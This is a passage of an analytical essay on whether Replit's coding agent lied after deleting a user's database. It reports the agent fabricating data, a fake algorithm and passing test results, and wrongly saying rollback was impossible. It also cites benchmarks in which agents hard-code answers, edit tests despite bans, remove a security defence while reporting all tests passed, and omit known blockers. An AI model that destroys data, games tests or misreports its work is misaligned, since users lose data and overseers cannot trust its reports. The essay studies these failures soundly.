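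The best argument for deception is that the falsehoods before the deletion (the fake algorithm, the performance report and the test results) all made the app look better than it was. Random errors should sometimes have made it look worse. But Lemkin had less reason to post about false alarms, so his complaints are a skewed sample. The rollback claim is also evidence against deception, because it made the accident sound worse. An agent trying to hide a deletion would have done better to restore the data before Lemkin logged in.

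The agent's admission is weak evidence that it lied, because the agent tended to agree with whatever Lemkin accused it of. Anthropic's tests are also only loosely comparable, since their scenarios gave the models something to gain by acting against people, and nobody has reported that Lemkin threatened to replace his agent. The tests make deception by a coding agent conceivable, but they are not evidence that it happened here.

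Within a week, Lemkin broadened his accusation from Replit's agent to the model behind it, and then to agents in general. On 22 July, in a post that SFist reproduces, he wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted, and that is by design", and called this "their crowning feature and bug". 20VC's *How Do All Providers Deal with Anthropic Dependency Risk* (2025), the page for a podcast episode with him two days later, lists "Why Claude Lies To You and Cannot Be Trusted" among the topics, followed by "You Cannot Trust Agents. Period." He presumably meant that the freedom that lets an agent build an app from a sentence also lets it do things nobody asked for. That may well be right, but it is a different claim from saying that this agent decided to deceive him.

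### Error without intent

The analyst Torsten Volk told TechTarget that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'", even when the result makes no sense in the bigger picture. SFist reports that Replit attributed the false rollback claim to "hallucination", the usual term for a model's fluent statement with no basis in fact. This is compatible with Masad's explanation that the agent lacked the relevant documentation.

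This view assumes the least, since it doesn't require the agent to have wanted anything. But Volk's description fits the agent's true statements just as well. The agent was also producing text that sounded right when it correctly told Lemkin that it had deleted the database. Prediction alone therefore doesn't explain why only some of its statements were false.

The missing documentation explains some of the difference, but not a false report that a unit test passed, because an agent that runs a unit test gets the result in its input.

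### A habit from training

Companies train coding models to predict text and also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a programming task many times, software scores each attempt by running tests, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The tests only approximate what the developers want. A program that just returns the expected answers for the test inputs gets the same score as one that works, so training also reinforces writing programs like that.

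*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no stand-in for the real goal is safe from such exploitation. It also cites an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which cheating in 1 percent of the examples in an earlier training stage primed a model to cheat heavily during reinforcement learning.

An agent with this habit could fabricate data and test results without planning to deceive anyone. If a matching algorithm proved too hard, it would write code that returned matches anyway, fill the empty tables with invented people, and report that the tests had passed. Biyani and Dvijotham come closest to endorsing this reading in *SpecGuard* (2026). They mention the Replit incident straight after describing agents that alter tests or hard-code answers, and call the failures related, but give no argument for the connection.

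Two benchmarks give a better idea of how strong the habit was in 2025. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with the test cases and the script that ran them. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder. The researchers kept some tests hidden, used language models to judge the solutions, and reviewed the suspicious ones themselves. The agents included Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4, which was one of the two models behind Lemkin's agent.

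On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code hard-coded answers 2.1 percent of the time. In another 20.7 percent it wrote what the researchers call a heuristic solution, which handles many of the test cases without solving the problem. Such a program might solve small inputs correctly and return 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. That sounds a lot like Lemkin's "fake algo". OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers in 0.7 percent of cases and wrote heuristic solutions in another 0.7 percent.

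The other nine problems had faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. On these, Claude Code hard-coded answers to three and Codex to four. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the increase is large. Gabor and colleagues do not count heuristic solutions as reward hacking, since they may be an honest best effort. Whether a heuristic solution misleads the user depends on what the agent says when it hands over the code, but the benchmark evaluates only the code.

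In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects and changed the tests to contradict the written description, either by altering one expected value or by adding a check that conflicted with an existing one. An agent could then pass only by cheating. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if the tests looked wrong and, in capital letters, not to change them. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks with an altered value and 54 percent of those with conflicting checks. When Claude models cheated on the conflicting tasks, they mostly edited the tests despite the capitalized ban, and Lemkin's agent likewise disregarded instructions he had written in capitals.

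Zhong and colleagues also let the agents abandon a task and flag it for a human, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54 to 9 percent. This counts against deception, because a model trying to deceive people would have little reason to flag the task. The cheating looks more like the result of a model continuing until something counts as success. But the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, and Lemkin's agent ran on Claude models.

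Lemkin's rule of thumb that Claude starts to cheat when a user keeps asking for the same thing also has some support. Allowing agents to resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 percent. The effect is modest, and the agents were responding to a test script rather than to a person who was getting angrier, as Lemkin was.

Both benchmarks tempt the agent to cheat, so their highest rates do not show how often agents cheat in everyday work. They also measure cheating on tests more than false reports to a user. *SpecGuard* describes a case that involved both cheating and a misleading report. The task required the agent to preserve a defence against session fixation, an attack in which someone plants a login session on a victim and then uses it. A test altered by researchers conflicted with the defence, so the agent removed the defence and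 reported that all the tests passed. This was true, but a user who relied on the report would have shipped code with a security hole.

Newer models still do this. Biyani and Dvijotham report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81 percent of their impossible tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". "Blocker" is programmers' slang for anything holding up the work.

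*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a summary from the system card, which says the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles". If the models knew of the obstacles, they didn't omit them for lack of information. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, but Mowshowitz does not find that reassuring because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

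The habit of making work look finished is real, and it fits the fake algorithm and the test results better than the other explanations do. It does not fit the rollback claim, because telling a customer that his data is gone forever doesn't make the work look finished.

### A user's misplaced trust

The Stack put much of the blame on Lemkin. It asked whether he was "gullible enough" to take the output of a probabilistic model "as gospel" without reading the manual. It called this an open question, but also described the affair as a storm in a "vibe-coded teacup". Its best evidence was the quick-start guide, which could have shown him that the agent was wrong about rollback.

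Lemkin partly agreed. TechTarget quotes one of the lessons he posted afterwards, "Accept your new role as QA engineer" (the person who checks software before anyone relies on it). He added that this was simply how software development works. On 22 July he advised people to understand exactly what data an agent can touch, "because they will touch it".

The Stack's criticism explains why Lemkin believed the agent about rollback, but not why the agent told him the tests had passed. It is also a little harsh on him, since Replit was selling the service to people who could not check the code. The same article mentions a study by the research non-profit METR, in which AI assistants made experienced developers 19 percent slower while the developers thought they were working faster. If professionals misjudge these tools that badly, Lemkin's mistake was fairly ordinary.

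### Three claims against the definition

Strictly defined, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Both parts are hard to apply to a language model. Whether a model believes a statement is false is hard to observe, so in practice we ask whether it had contrary information and used it. The best evidence of intent to deceive would be reasoning written before the statement, or a change in behaviour when the chance of being caught changes.

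Even a complete record may not show whether an agent lied. In one of Zhong and colleagues' transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that contradicted its task by citing "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would keep working. Although the researchers had the transcript and knew the test was wrong, they could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

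The rollback claim probably doesn't meet the first part of the definition of lying, because the agent seems to have lacked the relevant documentation. Replit could test this by replaying the conversation with the right help page added. If the agent then gave the correct answer, the missing page would be enough to explain the mistake. The claim would look much more like a lie if the agent still said that recovery was impossible, or if Replit found in the logs that it had already looked at the saved checkpoints.

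The agent's claims about test results are harder to excuse. If it ran the tests, saw failures and reported a pass, it contradicted the output it had just received. If it never ran them, its report was inconsistent with its own list of commands, although in a long session the software may have cut or condensed the earlier part of that list. If it wrote tests that could not fail, its report was not a lie. The output of the test run would distinguish these cases. Showing intent would also require either reasoning in which the agent planned to keep the failure from Lemkin, or repeated trials in which it reported failures honestly only when he was likely to find them. Without such evidence, a trained habit of reporting success explains a false pass equally well.

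**The invented people** in the database are not statements, so they become part of a lie only when somebody presents them as real. If the agent told Lemkin that it had imported 4,000 contacts, it made a false claim, and the command that generated the names would show that it had the information to know the claim was false. If it called them sample data in a message he overlooked, it did not lie. It may also have said nothing, which could mislead him just as thoroughly but would fall outside the strict definition of lying. Reading the chat log would resolve most of these questions.

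### How incident databases classified it

In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, software labelled the incident "lack of capability or robustness" and "unintentional", using a taxonomy of AI risks developed at MIT. The "unintentional" label doesn't establish that the agent made an honest error, because the page defines intent as whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal". An agent that lied deliberately during an accident could get the same label.

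The capability label fits the deletion and perhaps the rollback claim. It doesn't cover the fabrications, which the same entry's description mentions. The taxonomy has a separate category for misinformation, but the entry puts the whole incident in one category.

The OECD monitor's summary goes too far in the other direction by claiming a cover-up, which implies a motive that nobody has established. It also omits the unit tests and the false claim about rollback, which are better examples of the agent misinforming its user. The same page later attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse", which is hard to reconcile with a cover-up.

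Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a catalogue of 487 records because they found that general databases do not consistently record how an agent went wrong. The catalogue covers details such as how independently the agent acted, what it could do and whether any safeguard held. It separates actual harm, such as the Replit deletion that opens the paper, from demonstrations by researchers. It also classes 92 records as safety failures with no attacker involved. But none of the fields described in the paper records whether the agent gave its user a truthful account. A researcher could use the registry to find other agents that destroyed data, but would have to read the records one at a time to find which of those agents also misreported it.
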